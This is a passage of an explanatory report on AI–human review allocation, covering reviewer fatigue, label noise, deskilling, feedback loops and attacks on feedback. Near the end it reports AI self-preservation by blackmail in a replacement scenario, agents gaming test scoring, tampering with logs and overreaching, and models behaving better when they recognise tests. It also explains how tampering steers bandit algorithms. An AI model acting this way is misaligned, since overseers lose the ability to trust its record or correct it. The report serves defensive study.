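| At first | 7% | 100% | 93% |
| Later, with a better agent | 3% | 100% | 97% |
| Later, with a tired user | 7% | 43% | 97% |

Known dangerous commands provide a more direct test, because users should refuse them even if their trust in the agent is justified. In Anthropic's tester study, testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop suggests fatigue, although each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Fatigue can be only part of the explanation, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

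Fewer prompts should also reduce fatigue, but they may not improve decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. Some participants set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. They blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who had to approve every action. Participants in the rule-setting group had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran. However, the designs differed in other ways too, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

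To be justified, trust in an agent should grow only for the kinds of action with a good record. Some behaviour fits this. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 57% were more willing to grant permission when they trusted the tool or its maker. People's actual settings are less selective. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created rules broad enough to approve almost any command.

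A user who bases trust on evidence should also become more cautious when the agent changes, because results from an old model are weaker evidence about a new one. Anthropic's autonomy data offer weak evidence that users don't do this much. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, from under 25 minutes to over 45. However, these were only the longest one in a thousand turns, and users may still have been watching during them.

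Comparing the same users before and after a model change would be a better test, particularly if it also recorded how long they spent on each prompt. Little is also known about whether developers who grant agents more autonomy look more carefully at the actions they still approve themselves, according to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). If they do, automatic approval may be a way to save attention for the actions that need it, but if they approve the remaining actions just as quickly, they are probably checking less overall.

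## What happens when human verdicts are unreliable or shaped by the allocation?

A user who approves an agent's command without reading it leaves a record that a person agreed with the AI. A routing policy that learns from such records treats every human verdict as the right answer. Errors in those verdicts, known as label noise, can lead to too much review if people make their own mistakes, or too little if they repeat the AI's.

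### Independent errors

If people are always right, the share of items on which they agree with the AI equals the AI's accuracy. Suppose instead that the AI is right with probability *a*, people are right with probability *h*, and their errors are independent. On yes/no verdicts they agree when both are right and also when both are wrong, since there is only one wrong answer. The agreement rate is therefore

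*ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*).

If human reviewers are right 90% of the time and an AI is right 85% of the time, they agree on 78% of items (76.5% where both are right and 1.5% where both are wrong). An organisation that mistakes this agreement rate for the AI's accuracy will conclude that the AI falls below the 80% threshold and keep paying for human review. Each item then costs 3 (2 for the review and 1 for human errors), while using the AI alone would cost 1.5.

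The 80% agreement threshold is also wrong. Under the cost rule, review should stop once the AI's accuracy reaches *h* − *R*/*E*, which is 70% for these reviewers. An AI with 70% accuracy would agree with them 66% of the time, so review should stop at 66% agreement. The error grows as reviewers become less accurate. If they are right less than 80% of the time, even a perfect AI cannot reach 80% agreement, and review never ends.

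An organisation that knows *h* can work backwards to the AI's accuracy:

*a* = (agreement rate − (1 − *h*)) / (2*h* − 1).

Here that gives (0.78 − 0.10)/0.80 = 85%. Dividing by 0.80 also magnifies chance variation, so measuring this AI to the same precision takes about twice as many reviews as it would with infallible reviewers.

### Copied verdicts

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong. Suppose reviewers see the AI's verdict and copy it in a share *c* of cases, judging the rest independently. The agreement rate becomes

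*c* + (1 − *c*)[*ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)].

An AI that is right 75% of the time agrees with independent reviewers on 70% of items. If the reviewers copy it half the time, agreement rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 85%. That is above the 80% threshold, so review stops. The table shows the same calculation for three AIs, with the cost per item from the running example.

| AI accuracy | Agreement, independent reviewers | Agreement, half copied | Cost if the AI decides | Cost, independent reviewers | Cost, half copied |
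|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 78% | 89% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.25 |
| 75% | 70% | 85% | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.75 |
| 65% | 62% | 81% | 3.5 | 3.0 | 4.25 |

For the 75% AI, stopping review happens to be cheaper, because fallible reviewers are not worth their fee. For the 65% AI, stopping is harmful, because independent review would be worth paying for, but copying raises the agreement rate to 81% and so ends review. Sending more items to the same reviewers would not help, because review with copying costs 4.25 per item, against 3.5 for the AI alone.

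High agreement doesn't prove that anyone is copying. If the AI that is 75% accurate also got wrong every item its reviewers got wrong, they would agree on 85% of items without any copying, because both would be right on 75% and both wrong on 10%. Some shared errors are likely wherever people and AI find the same items hard.

### Attention under automation

People who mostly watch an automated system also become worse at noticing its failures. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested a remedy in a flight simulation. In three 30-minute sessions, participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated system looked after the engine. They also had to notice when the automation failed.

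One group's engine task stayed automated throughout. Everyone in a second group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In a third group, only participants who had been catching too few failures did so. All the groups performed poorly for the first 40 minutes. Once the task was automated again, the second and third groups caught significantly more failures than the first.

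A navy report edited by Morrison (1993), *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) Program*, gives figures for what appears to be the same experiment, with 18 non-pilots. They caught about 35% of failures in the first 40 minutes. In the ten minutes after the manual spell, the two groups that had one caught about 60%, and the control group caught roughly 30%. In a related study, people who did the engine task by hand caught more than 75%.

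The advantage shrank over the next half hour. In a further experiment, a second manual spell 30 minutes after the first helped keep detection above its original level. Experienced pilots also benefited from a manual spell, though they did better than non-pilots from the start. The fixed schedule worked about as well as the one triggered by poor performance, but the groups were so small that only a large difference between the schedules would have shown up.

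The timing of manual work and help also matters. In *Adaptive Aiding and Adaptive Task Allocation Enhance Human-Machine Interaction*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn gave 24 pilots an hour-long simulated flight with a busy start, a quiet middle and a busy end. One group took over the engine task in the quiet period and had help with altitude in the busy ones. This group caught more automation failures than a control group, even after the engine task was automated again. A group with the opposite schedule did no better than the control group. The first group had both well-timed practice and well-timed help, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It does suggest giving reviewers extra manual work when the queue is short.

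These pilots were doing several tasks at once, whereas a content moderator usually judges one item at a time. The results apply most directly to people who supervise a running system, such as a developer watching an agent work.

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 experiments on adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between people and machines as conditions change. The comparison groups had either fixed automation or none. Effects are in Hedges' *g*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. Adaptive automation improved task performance by about 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.60), which means the average person using it did better than about 64% of the comparison group. It also improved the handling of failures by about 0.30 (0.05 to 0.55), reduced workload by about 0.50 (0.25 to 0.75) and raised trust by about 0.40.

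The analysis mixes two comparisons, so part of the benefit may come from having any automation rather than from adapting it. Effects were largest when systems switched in response to the person's state, such as high workload. They were smallest and least consistent when systems switched because performance dropped, partly because people could take the switch as a rebuke. A policy that takes items away from a reviewer after a few mistakes might have the same problem.

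### Loss of skill

Only two of Johnson's 35 studies tested how well people did the task by hand afterwards. One found no difference and the other found a slight decline. Better-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and then switched it on or off depending on the date. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it in the three months after. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained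 after adjustment for patients' age and sex. With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%, no better than before it was introduced.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, raised three objections in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so doctors may have been rushed or tired. Other changes in how the clinics worked could also have lowered detection. Three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose a skill, so they may only have changed their habits.

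Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the rise in workload. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed in ways the data don't capture. The reason for the examination was unknown in 37% of cases. The largest drops were at the two centres with the highest initial rates, as would be expected if those rates had been high partly by luck. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination hardly changed.

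A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
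|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate after the AI period differed significantly from its starting rate. For experienced doctors, the result is consistent with a drop of up to about five percentage points. Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. Such fading would fit a change of habit better than a loss of ability. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls the Polish result an early signal, and its search found no other direct evidence.

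Even a temporary decline in human accuracy matters for a routing policy, because the AI is in use every day. Suppose people are right 95% of the time, so the deferral threshold is 75%, and the AI is right 70% of the time in one category. People handle that category at a cost of 2.5 per item, compared with 3 if the AI handled it. If human accuracy falls to 85% because the AI now does most of the other work, the threshold falls to 65% and this category goes to the AI as well. The data support that decision, but each item now costs 3 instead of 2.5, and people get even less practice.

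In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the job, which is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI fails or misleads. They recommend scheduled practice without AI, and separate audits of performance with and without it. The cost rule can include this practice. If people who are right 95% of the time review items on which the AI is 90% accurate, each item costs 2.5, compared with 1 if left to the AI. Two hundred such items would cost an extra 300. If this practice prevented the decline described above, it would save 500 on every 1,000 items in the harder category.

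### Rare violations

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for target objects in cluttered images, as a baggage screener does. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

A routing policy changes how common violations are in what people see. Violations are common among deferred items but rare in a random audit of posts that the AI has confidently left up, so reviewers are most likely to miss violations when checking the AI's most trusted verdicts. Suppose 1% of those posts are violations and reviewers miss 30% of them. An audit of 1,000 posts would find about seven violations instead of ten, making the AI look more accurate than it is. Wolfe's task was a visual search, so the miss rate for judging text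 against a policy could be quite different.

### Runaway feedback loops

Errors can also build up when a policy sends reviewers back to where they have already found something. *Look and You Will Find It* (Weerts, Theunissen and Willemsen, 2023) describes how this happens in fraud detection. A model trained on data in which one group is overrepresented raises more alerts about that group, investigators find more fraud in the group because they check it more, and retraining strengthens the pattern. The paper's real-world example of biased selection is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration used citizenship as a risk factor and wrongly accused many applicants of fraud.

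In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Danielle Ensign and colleagues mathematically analysed software that sends patrols to places with a record of crime and then learns from the crimes that the patrols discover. Their model is an urn in which each ball stands for a recorded crime, and the ball's colour shows which of two neighbourhoods the crime was recorded in.

1. The software draws a ball at random, sends a patrol to that neighbourhood, and puts the ball back.
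2. If the patrol discovers a crime, the software adds another ball of the same colour.

If patrols are equally likely to discover crime in both neighbourhoods, collecting more data never corrects a biased start. If the model starts with 30 balls for one neighbourhood and 10 for the other, the first will keep receiving 75% of patrols on average, indefinitely, even though the two are identical.

If the rates differ, the neighbourhood with the higher rate eventually gets almost all the patrols. Suppose a patrol discovers a crime 20% of the time in neighbourhood A and 10% of the time in B, and the urn starts with 10 balls for each. Ignoring random variation, about 91% of new patrols go to A once there have been 5,850 patrols. By then, patrols have discovered 990 crimes in A and 90 in B, so crime appears eleven times as common in A when it is actually twice as common.

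The correction counts a discovery less if the patrol was likely to visit that neighbourhood. When a patrol discovers a crime, the software adds a ball only with a probability equal to the other neighbourhood's current share of the urn. If *p* is A's share, balls for A arrive at a rate of *p* × 0.2 × (1 − *p*) and balls for B at (1 − *p*) × 0.1 × *p*. The ratio is two to one whatever *p* is, so A's share settles at two thirds. The correction uses the same idea as inverse-probability weighting and also fails if one place gets no visits. If reviewers can turn down assignments, as in Gao and colleagues' setting, the relevant probability is the chance that an item is selected multiplied by the chance that someone accepts it.

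Exploration also weakens the loop. Weerts and colleagues simulated fraud detection on card transactions with a true fraud rate of 10% for both men and women, but the initial training data showed more fraud for one sex. Without exploration, a high initial rate led to false alerts and excessive scrutiny of that group. Reviewing some of the transactions the model was least sure about reduced the harm, and worked better than choosing transactions at random.

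Weerts and colleagues assume in their simulation that investigators always reach the right verdict, but note that this may not hold if people scrutinise some types of alert more than others. Neither correction would then be enough. Suppose two groups both have a true violation rate of 10%, but reviewers wrongly confirm 5% of the harmless items in the group with the worse reputation. They will report a rate of 10% + 4.5% = 14.5% for that group, however evenly the policy divides reviews between the two.

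### Blind reviews, seeded items and repeated labels

All these corrections need to know how often people are wrong and how often they copy. In a blind second review, another person judges the item without seeing the AI's verdict or the first reviewer's. If reviewers who see the AI's verdict agree with it at a rate *s*, and blind reviewers of similar items agree at a rate *m*, the share of copied verdicts is

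*c* = (*s* − *m*)/(1 − *m*).

With the 75% AI above, *s* is 85% and *m* is 70%, so *c* is 0.15/0.30, or one half. About 400 reviews of each kind would be enough to show the gap clearly.

Two blind reviews of each item can also be used to estimate how accurate reviewers are. If both reviewers are right with probability *h* and err independently, they agree on a share *h*² + (1 − *h*)² of items. Agreement of 82% implies that *h* is 90%. By the earlier formula, the AI's 70% agreement with blind reviewers then implies that it is 75% accurate. But if reviewers misunderstand the rules in the same way, they will agree too often, and this method will overestimate their accuracy.

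Blind review gives up any help the AI's verdict provides, so an organisation may prefer to use it only on a random sample. The organisation can also ask reviewers to record their own verdict before they see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which Budzyń and colleagues suggest studying as a protection against loss of skill.

Seeded items are test items with known answers, mixed in with ordinary work. They measure human errors directly, including errors that reviewers share. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 seeded violations, their true catch rate is probably between about 60% and 80%. Dividing the seven violations found in the earlier audit by 0.7 then gives an estimate of 10. Seeding also makes violations less rare, which may keep reviewers alert.

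An organisation can test for copying by attaching a deliberately wrong AI verdict to a seeded item. Reviewers with 90% accuracy would accept that verdict 10% of the time if they judged independently, and 55% of the time if they copied half of all verdicts. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands was similar, although its permission prompt was a request for approval and included no verdict. Seeded items have to look like ordinary work, and the organisation must exclude them when it estimates the AI's accuracy.

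Repeated labels reduce errors that reviewers make independently. If three reviewers are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97.2% of the time. Calling the third reviewer only when the first two disagree gives the same accuracy with an average of 2.18 reviews. In the running example, this raises the total cost per item, including errors, from 3 with a single reviewer to 4.64. Getting a second opinion on every item lowers the total cost only if an error costs more than about 33. Repeated labels are therefore more useful for the small sample that the policy learns from, where each mistake affects many later decisions.

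### Treating a verdict as evidence

Instead of accepting or rejecting a human verdict, a system can combine it with what the AI already knows. Suppose a calibrated AI gives a post a 90% chance of being harmful. The reviewer, who catches 70% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, calls it harmless. If the reviewer's errors are independent of the AI's, the chance that the post is harmful is

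(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 74%.

The human reviewer's verdict lowers the estimated probability that the post is harmful, but the post is still more likely harmful than not. A rule that always follows the human verdict would leave it up.

Montreuil and colleagues learn such corrections automatically for numerical forecasts. Their method adds an adjustment to the expert's answer, based on how far that answer is from the system's own prediction. This cubic formula can remove a constant bias, shrink exaggerated answers, and treat large disagreements differently from small ones. The system fits one version to each expert's record and another to all experts together, then gives more weight to whichever has worked better for that expert. A new expert can start with a correction learned from others.

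In tests on one artificial data set and three series of weather data, this method had a lower total cost than seven methods that used experts' answers unchanged. Its advantage over the best of the seven was about 2% to 7% on the weather data. A rival routing method did equally well on three of the four data sets when it used the same corrections, so most of the gain seems to come from correcting the answers rather than from better choices about whom to ask.

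The experts in these tests were forecasting models and simulated sensors, not people, and their errors are probably more regular than those of a tired or biased reviewer. The method also needs the true outcome every time. In content moderation, the human verdict is often the only answer available, and an organisation cannot learn a reviewer's errors from that reviewer's own verdicts. It would first need seeded items, independent blind reviews or later outcomes such as successful appeals, and it would have to keep collecting them because reviewers' error rates can change with the work they receive.

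## What happens when someone games the feedback?

Honest mistakes and copied verdicts mislead a policy unintentionally, but four parties also have reasons to mislead it deliberately. Each can influence a different part of the feedback.

| Party | Reason to game | What they can influence |
|---|---|---|
| People who submit items | To get a post, payment or shipment past review | Which items arrive, when they arrive and what they look like |
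| The AI under review | Training that rewards high scores, however the model gets them | Its own verdicts, and sometimes the records of them |
| Reviewers paid by volume | More items per hour bring more pay | How carefully they check, and what verdict they enter |
| Managers judged by a metric | A good figure brings a bonus or a bigger budget | What the metric counts, and which items go into the sample |

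### People who submit items

Submitters can mislead a policy even when every human verdict is correct. Suppose the AI is right on 70% of the genuine items in a category, and spammers add easy items that the AI always gets right. The lower-bound policy hands a category to the AI after about 312 reviews at 90% observed accuracy. If the spammers planted 208 of those items, the AI would be right on about 281 of the 312, or 90%, and human review would stop. The spammers could then send the posts they wanted to get through.

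Fraudsters also look for the edge of the rule. *FraudFox* describes how they probe Amazon's defences and then gather just below the line at which an order goes to an investigator. The line depends on the order's price *v* and its estimated probability of fraud. An order passes if that probability is below

1 − (*vd* − *c*)/(*v*(*m* + *d*) + *f*),

where *m* is the profit margin, *d* the share of the price lost to fraud, *c* the cost of an investigation and *f* the cost of bothering an honest customer. With a 10% margin, a 90% loss, a $10 investigation and a $20 cost of bothering a customer, a $50 order passes at any fraud probability below 50%. A $500 order passes only below about 15%. A fraudster can therefore split a large purchase into small ones, or make it look slightly less risky.

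FraudFox responds by giving orders near the line more weight when it updates its model, and the weight falls exponentially with distance. Amazon uses the system in production, but the paper describes the fall in losses only as visible. Its test of adaptation used artificial data in which a near-perfect risk signal and a useless one suddenly swapped places. FraudFox recovered, and recovered faster when it discounted old data, while a fixed model stayed wrong. The test shows recovery from one sudden change, which is easier than keeping up with an opponent who reacts to each new rule.

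To find fraud just below the review cut-off, a retailer needs to know what happened to orders that nobody investigated. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* notes that card issuers report some of this fraud. A content platform would have to audit posts just below its own cut-off instead.

Meta provides better field evidence of adaptation. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes a learning system that chooses how to respond to accounts suspected of scraping (collecting user data automatically), for example by showing a puzzle, ending a session or disabling the account. In early spring 2023, Meta added a warning that users had to acknowledge before continuing. In a controlled test with about 800,000 accounts in each group, adding the warning cut scraping by 15%, and the system chose it 13% of the time.

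A month later, the system selected the warning only 4% of the time. Some scrapers had learned to get past the warning, and their traffic resumed almost immediately after it appeared. The system retrains every day, mostly on recent data, and keeps exploring, so it could switch to other responses without anyone rewriting the rules. Total scraping still fell by 24% over the month, although this was a before-and-after comparison, so other causes may have contributed.

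### Exploiting earned trust

An attacker can exploit a source's good record. Suppose a source, such as a vendor's model or an account whose reports a platform has learned to accept, has given 360 correct verdicts out of 400, and people now audit a random 2% of its items. Someone then takes over the source, and it starts to get every item wrong.

Auditing 2% of items finds the first failure after 50 items on average, and within 149 items with 95% probability. But a source with 90% accuracy normally fails one audit in ten, so one failure is no cause for alarm. The plain average of all results is still exactly 80% after 50 observed failures (360 out of 450) and falls below 80% only with the 51st, which takes about 2,550 items.

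The table compares this rule with others. A change detector adds to its score after each failure, subtracts after each success, keeps the score at or above zero, and raises an alarm at log(1,000), or 6.9. The amounts added and subtracted depend on the size of the fall in accuracy it is designed to detect. The last column uses the running example's costs.

| Rule for withdrawing trust | Failures needed | Items on average | Extra cost compared with human review |
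|---|---|---|---|
| Detector tuned to a fall from 90% to 10% | 4 | 200 | 1,600 |
| Lower bound on accuracy, 10,000-item horizon | 6 | 300 | 2,400 |
| Average of the last 50 audits | 6 | 300 | 2,400 |
| Detector tuned to a fall from 90% to 70% | 7 | 350 | 2,700 |
| Average of the last 100 audits | 12 | 600 | 4,700 |
| Average of all results | 51 | 2,550 | 20,000 |

The lower bound falls below the threshold quickly here because 360 successes out of 400 were only just enough for the AI to work independently. With 3,600 out of 4,000, it would take 346 failures to push the lower bound below the threshold and 501 for the plain average. A longer record therefore lets an attacker cause more failures before the AI loses its independence.

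A short memory removes most of that advantage, but it causes more false alarms. At any given time, a source that is still 90% accurate has about a 1% chance of scoring below 80% on its last 50 audits. A short memory also drops evidence of bad behaviour sooner. If people go back to reviewing everything, 50 correct verdicts remove the failures from the record, and the source can start gaming the feedback again.

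An attacker who knows the rule can also choose a pattern that it handles badly. The detector tuned to a collapse subtracts as much for a correct verdict as it adds for a failure, so it would usually miss a fall to 70%. A source that is normally right 90% of the time can deliberately misjudge another 10% of items and stay at the 80% threshold indefinitely. If those are the items on which errors do most harm, its average accuracy will not reflect the damage. The customs importers with sporadic fraud may have mixed honest and dishonest declarations for this reason, although their motives cannot be determined from inspection records.

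### Tampering with the results

Some attackers can change the recorded results by filing false reports, bribing a reviewer or editing the logs. Research on these attacks treats the allocation policy as a bandit algorithm. In review, the algorithm might choose between two automated reviewers and receive a reward based on how well the chosen one did.

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker can make a bandit algorithm settle on a poor option with little tampering. Whenever the algorithm tries a different option, the attacker lowers the reported reward just enough to make that option look worse than the poor one. The algorithm then has little reason to try it again, so the attacker rarely has to act, and the total tampering grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Inflating the poor option's rewards instead would require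 tampering in nearly every round.

An attacker can tamper with feedback to trap an algorithm on the worse option, even if the algorithm is optimistic about options it is uncertain about. In one simulation with two options, an epsilon-greedy algorithm that explored less over time chose the worse option in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without tampering. An algorithm based on upper confidence bounds, which is optimistic in this way, chose the worse option in all but two of ten million rounds, compared with 156 rounds without tampering.

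Later attacks needed less tampering and worked against more algorithms. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, reduced the total tampering needed to attack upper confidence bound algorithms to about the square root of the logarithm of the number of rounds. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proved that an attacker can steer any algorithm whose average regret shrinks to zero, using average tampering per round that also shrinks to zero.

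However, these attackers have unusual powers. They see which option the algorithm chose before they tamper with the reward, and Jun and colleagues also let them change it by any amount. The attack Jun and colleagues describe on upper confidence bounds makes one very large change near the start. If the feedback is a yes/no verdict, an attacker can only flip it, so the same effect would take more interventions.

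### Limiting the damage from tampering

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, looked for algorithms whose losses grow gradually with the amount of tampering. Their examples include bots that repeatedly trigger a competitor's advertisement without clicking on it, to make it look unpopular. Standard algorithms are vulnerable because they base most of their decisions on a few early observations. An attacker who corrupts those observations can make the algorithm permanently eliminate the best option.

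If the organisation can put a limit on the number of fake verdicts, it can widen its confidence bounds to allow for them. Suppose up to 20 human verdicts could be fake. A record of 360 correct verdicts in 400 might then really be 340, or 85%. The lower bound on the AI's accuracy drops from 81% to 75%, so people keep reviewing. At 90% observed accuracy, the AI would need about 670 reviews before it could work without human review, compared with 312 if all verdicts are genuine. With 40 possible fakes, it would need about 970. The number of extra reviews is roughly proportional to the number of possible fakes, so a small amount of tampering no longer causes a permanent mistake.

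If the amount of tampering is unknown, Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of the learning algorithm side by side. Fast copies handle most rounds and reach early conclusions, while slow copies handle a small random share. A copy that handles 1% of rounds receives on average only 1% of the tampering, so its conclusions are more reliable, and the faster copies also drop any option it eliminates. They also proved that if an algorithm has logarithmic regret without tampering, its regret must grow at least in proportion to the amount of tampering.

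This defence works only if the attacker has to act before knowing which option the algorithm will pick. That might be true of false reports about a post, but a corrupt reviewer or a program that edits logs can act after seeing the choice. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) shows that an attacker who must act first has to tamper in almost every round to keep an algorithm away from the best option, while one who acts afterwards needs to tamper only when the algorithm picks that option. Against the paper's own algorithm for unknown amounts of tampering, tampering that totals about √*T* over *T* rounds is enough to make regret grow in proportion to *T*. For 10,000 rounds, that total is about 100, ignoring constants.

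The table shows how the guarantees have developed. *K* is the number of options, *C* the total amount of tampering, Δ the difference in average reward between the best and second-best options, and *d* the number of features that describe an option. The formulas leave out constants and logarithms. Two of the results come from *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) and Hu and Chen's *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025). The last comes from Di and Gu's *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026).

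| Result | When the attacker acts | Must the policy know *C*? | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | Before the choice | No | *K*²*C*/Δ + *K*/Δ |
| *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* | Before the choice | No | *KC* + *K*/Δ |
| Hu and Chen | Before the choice | No | *C* + *K*/Δ |
| Wang and colleagues | After the choice | Yes | *KC* + *K*/Δ |
| Wang and colleagues | After the choice | No | √(*KT*) + *KC*² |
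| Di and Gu | After the choice | Yes | √(*dT*) + *dC* |

Di and Gu's result, from October 2026, covers the hardest setting in the table, in which the true rewards may also change in response to the algorithm. Up to logarithmic factors, the first term matches the best known rate without tampering, and no algorithm can improve on the second. Their method takes too long to compute when there are very many options.

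Many algorithms use inverse-probability weighting, so an attacker can stay inactive until the algorithm makes a rare choice, then tamper with a result that counts many times over. Di and Gu address this by replacing the inverse probability with a separate limit on how much each observation can change the estimate. Random audits have the same weakness. With a 2% audit rate, each error found counts as 50. If people audit 200 of 10,000 items and a corrupt auditor hides four errors, the estimated error rate falls by two percentage points.

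All these guarantees assume that each choice produces some feedback, even if an attacker has altered it. Under selective feedback, an attacker who gets the policy to stop human review doesn't need to interfere again, because there are no later results to correct the mistake.

### AI models that recognise a test

A model that behaves better when it is being tested can distort its record without access to the logs. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

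Models can behave very differently when they recognise a test. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues placed Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55% of runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it stated that the situation was a test. The runs may have differed in other ways, so this does not prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour. Even so, a low rate of misconduct in an obvious test is weak evidence about real use.

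Suppose an AI is right on 95% of items that look like tests and 75% of ordinary ones. If an organisation measures its accuracy on seeded items that look artificial, the AI will pass the 80% threshold, but each ordinary item it handles will cost an average of 2.5, compared with 2 for an infallible reviewer. Choosing items to audit at random after the AI has given its verdict avoids this problem, because nothing about an item reveals that a person will check it.

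Models may also try to influence the scoring. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, found in its June progress report that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or to appear to have completed them. It was not aware of agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

In a more serious case a month later, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test coordinated an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. One of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026), adds in a summary of the report that the agents spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept cheats and also tried to tamper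 with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed.

The incident involved a test and does not show that agents tamper with routine review. But a routing policy that learns from scores or logs depends on the same kind of record. If the AI under review can alter that record, the policy's estimate of the AI's accuracy may be useless, no matter how many items the estimate is based on.

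### Reviewers paid by volume

Reviewers who earn a fee per item have a reason to work faster than accuracy allows. Suppose the fee is 50 cents and a careful review takes three minutes, so a careful reviewer earns $10 an hour. Accepting the AI's verdict without checking it takes ten seconds, which saves time worth about 47 cents at that rate.

If 1% of items are seeded tests and the AI's displayed verdict is wrong on a quarter of those, a reviewer who accepts every verdict without checking gets caught on one item in 400. To make careful work more profitable than this, the penalty for each failed test would have to exceed about $189, or 19 hours' pay. Because this reviewer always agrees with the AI, the allocation policy would also reduce human review.

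Patent offices provide some evidence from real reviewers. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman studied American examiners, who get less time per application as they are promoted. With less time, they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents. Examiners have production targets rather than a fee per item, but the pressure is similar. Approving an application also takes less work than justifying a refusal.

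Paying by results does not necessarily solve the problem. *Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies options that choose their own results, as two outside review firms could by deciding how much effort to put in. Suppose one firm can deliver work worth 1 per item and the other work worth 0.8, and each keeps whatever value it does not deliver. If they compete, the better firm delivers slightly more than 0.8, gets nearly all the work and keeps about 0.2 per item. If both deliver nothing, their results are identical, so a learning policy divides the work equally. Averaged over all items, the better firm then keeps 0.5 and the other 0.4, which is more than either keeps by competing.

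Braverman and colleagues proved that every algorithm with low regret against arbitrary rewards is open to this kind of collusion in some cases. The firms don't need to communicate or see each other's results, as long as they can see who gets the work. Low regret doesn't prevent this because regret is measured against the results the best option delivered, and here both firms deliver nothing. The proof shows that such an arrangement can be stable, but not that real firms would find it.

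The proposed remedy resembles a second-price auction. The organisation asks each firm how much it can deliver and sets payments that make it worthwhile to answer honestly. It then gives the work to the best firm, on condition that the firm delivers at least as much as the second-best could, and drops the firm if it falls short. In the example, the organisation gets 0.8 per item, and no method can guarantee more than the second-best firm's level. The remedy fails if the firms' abilities change over time.

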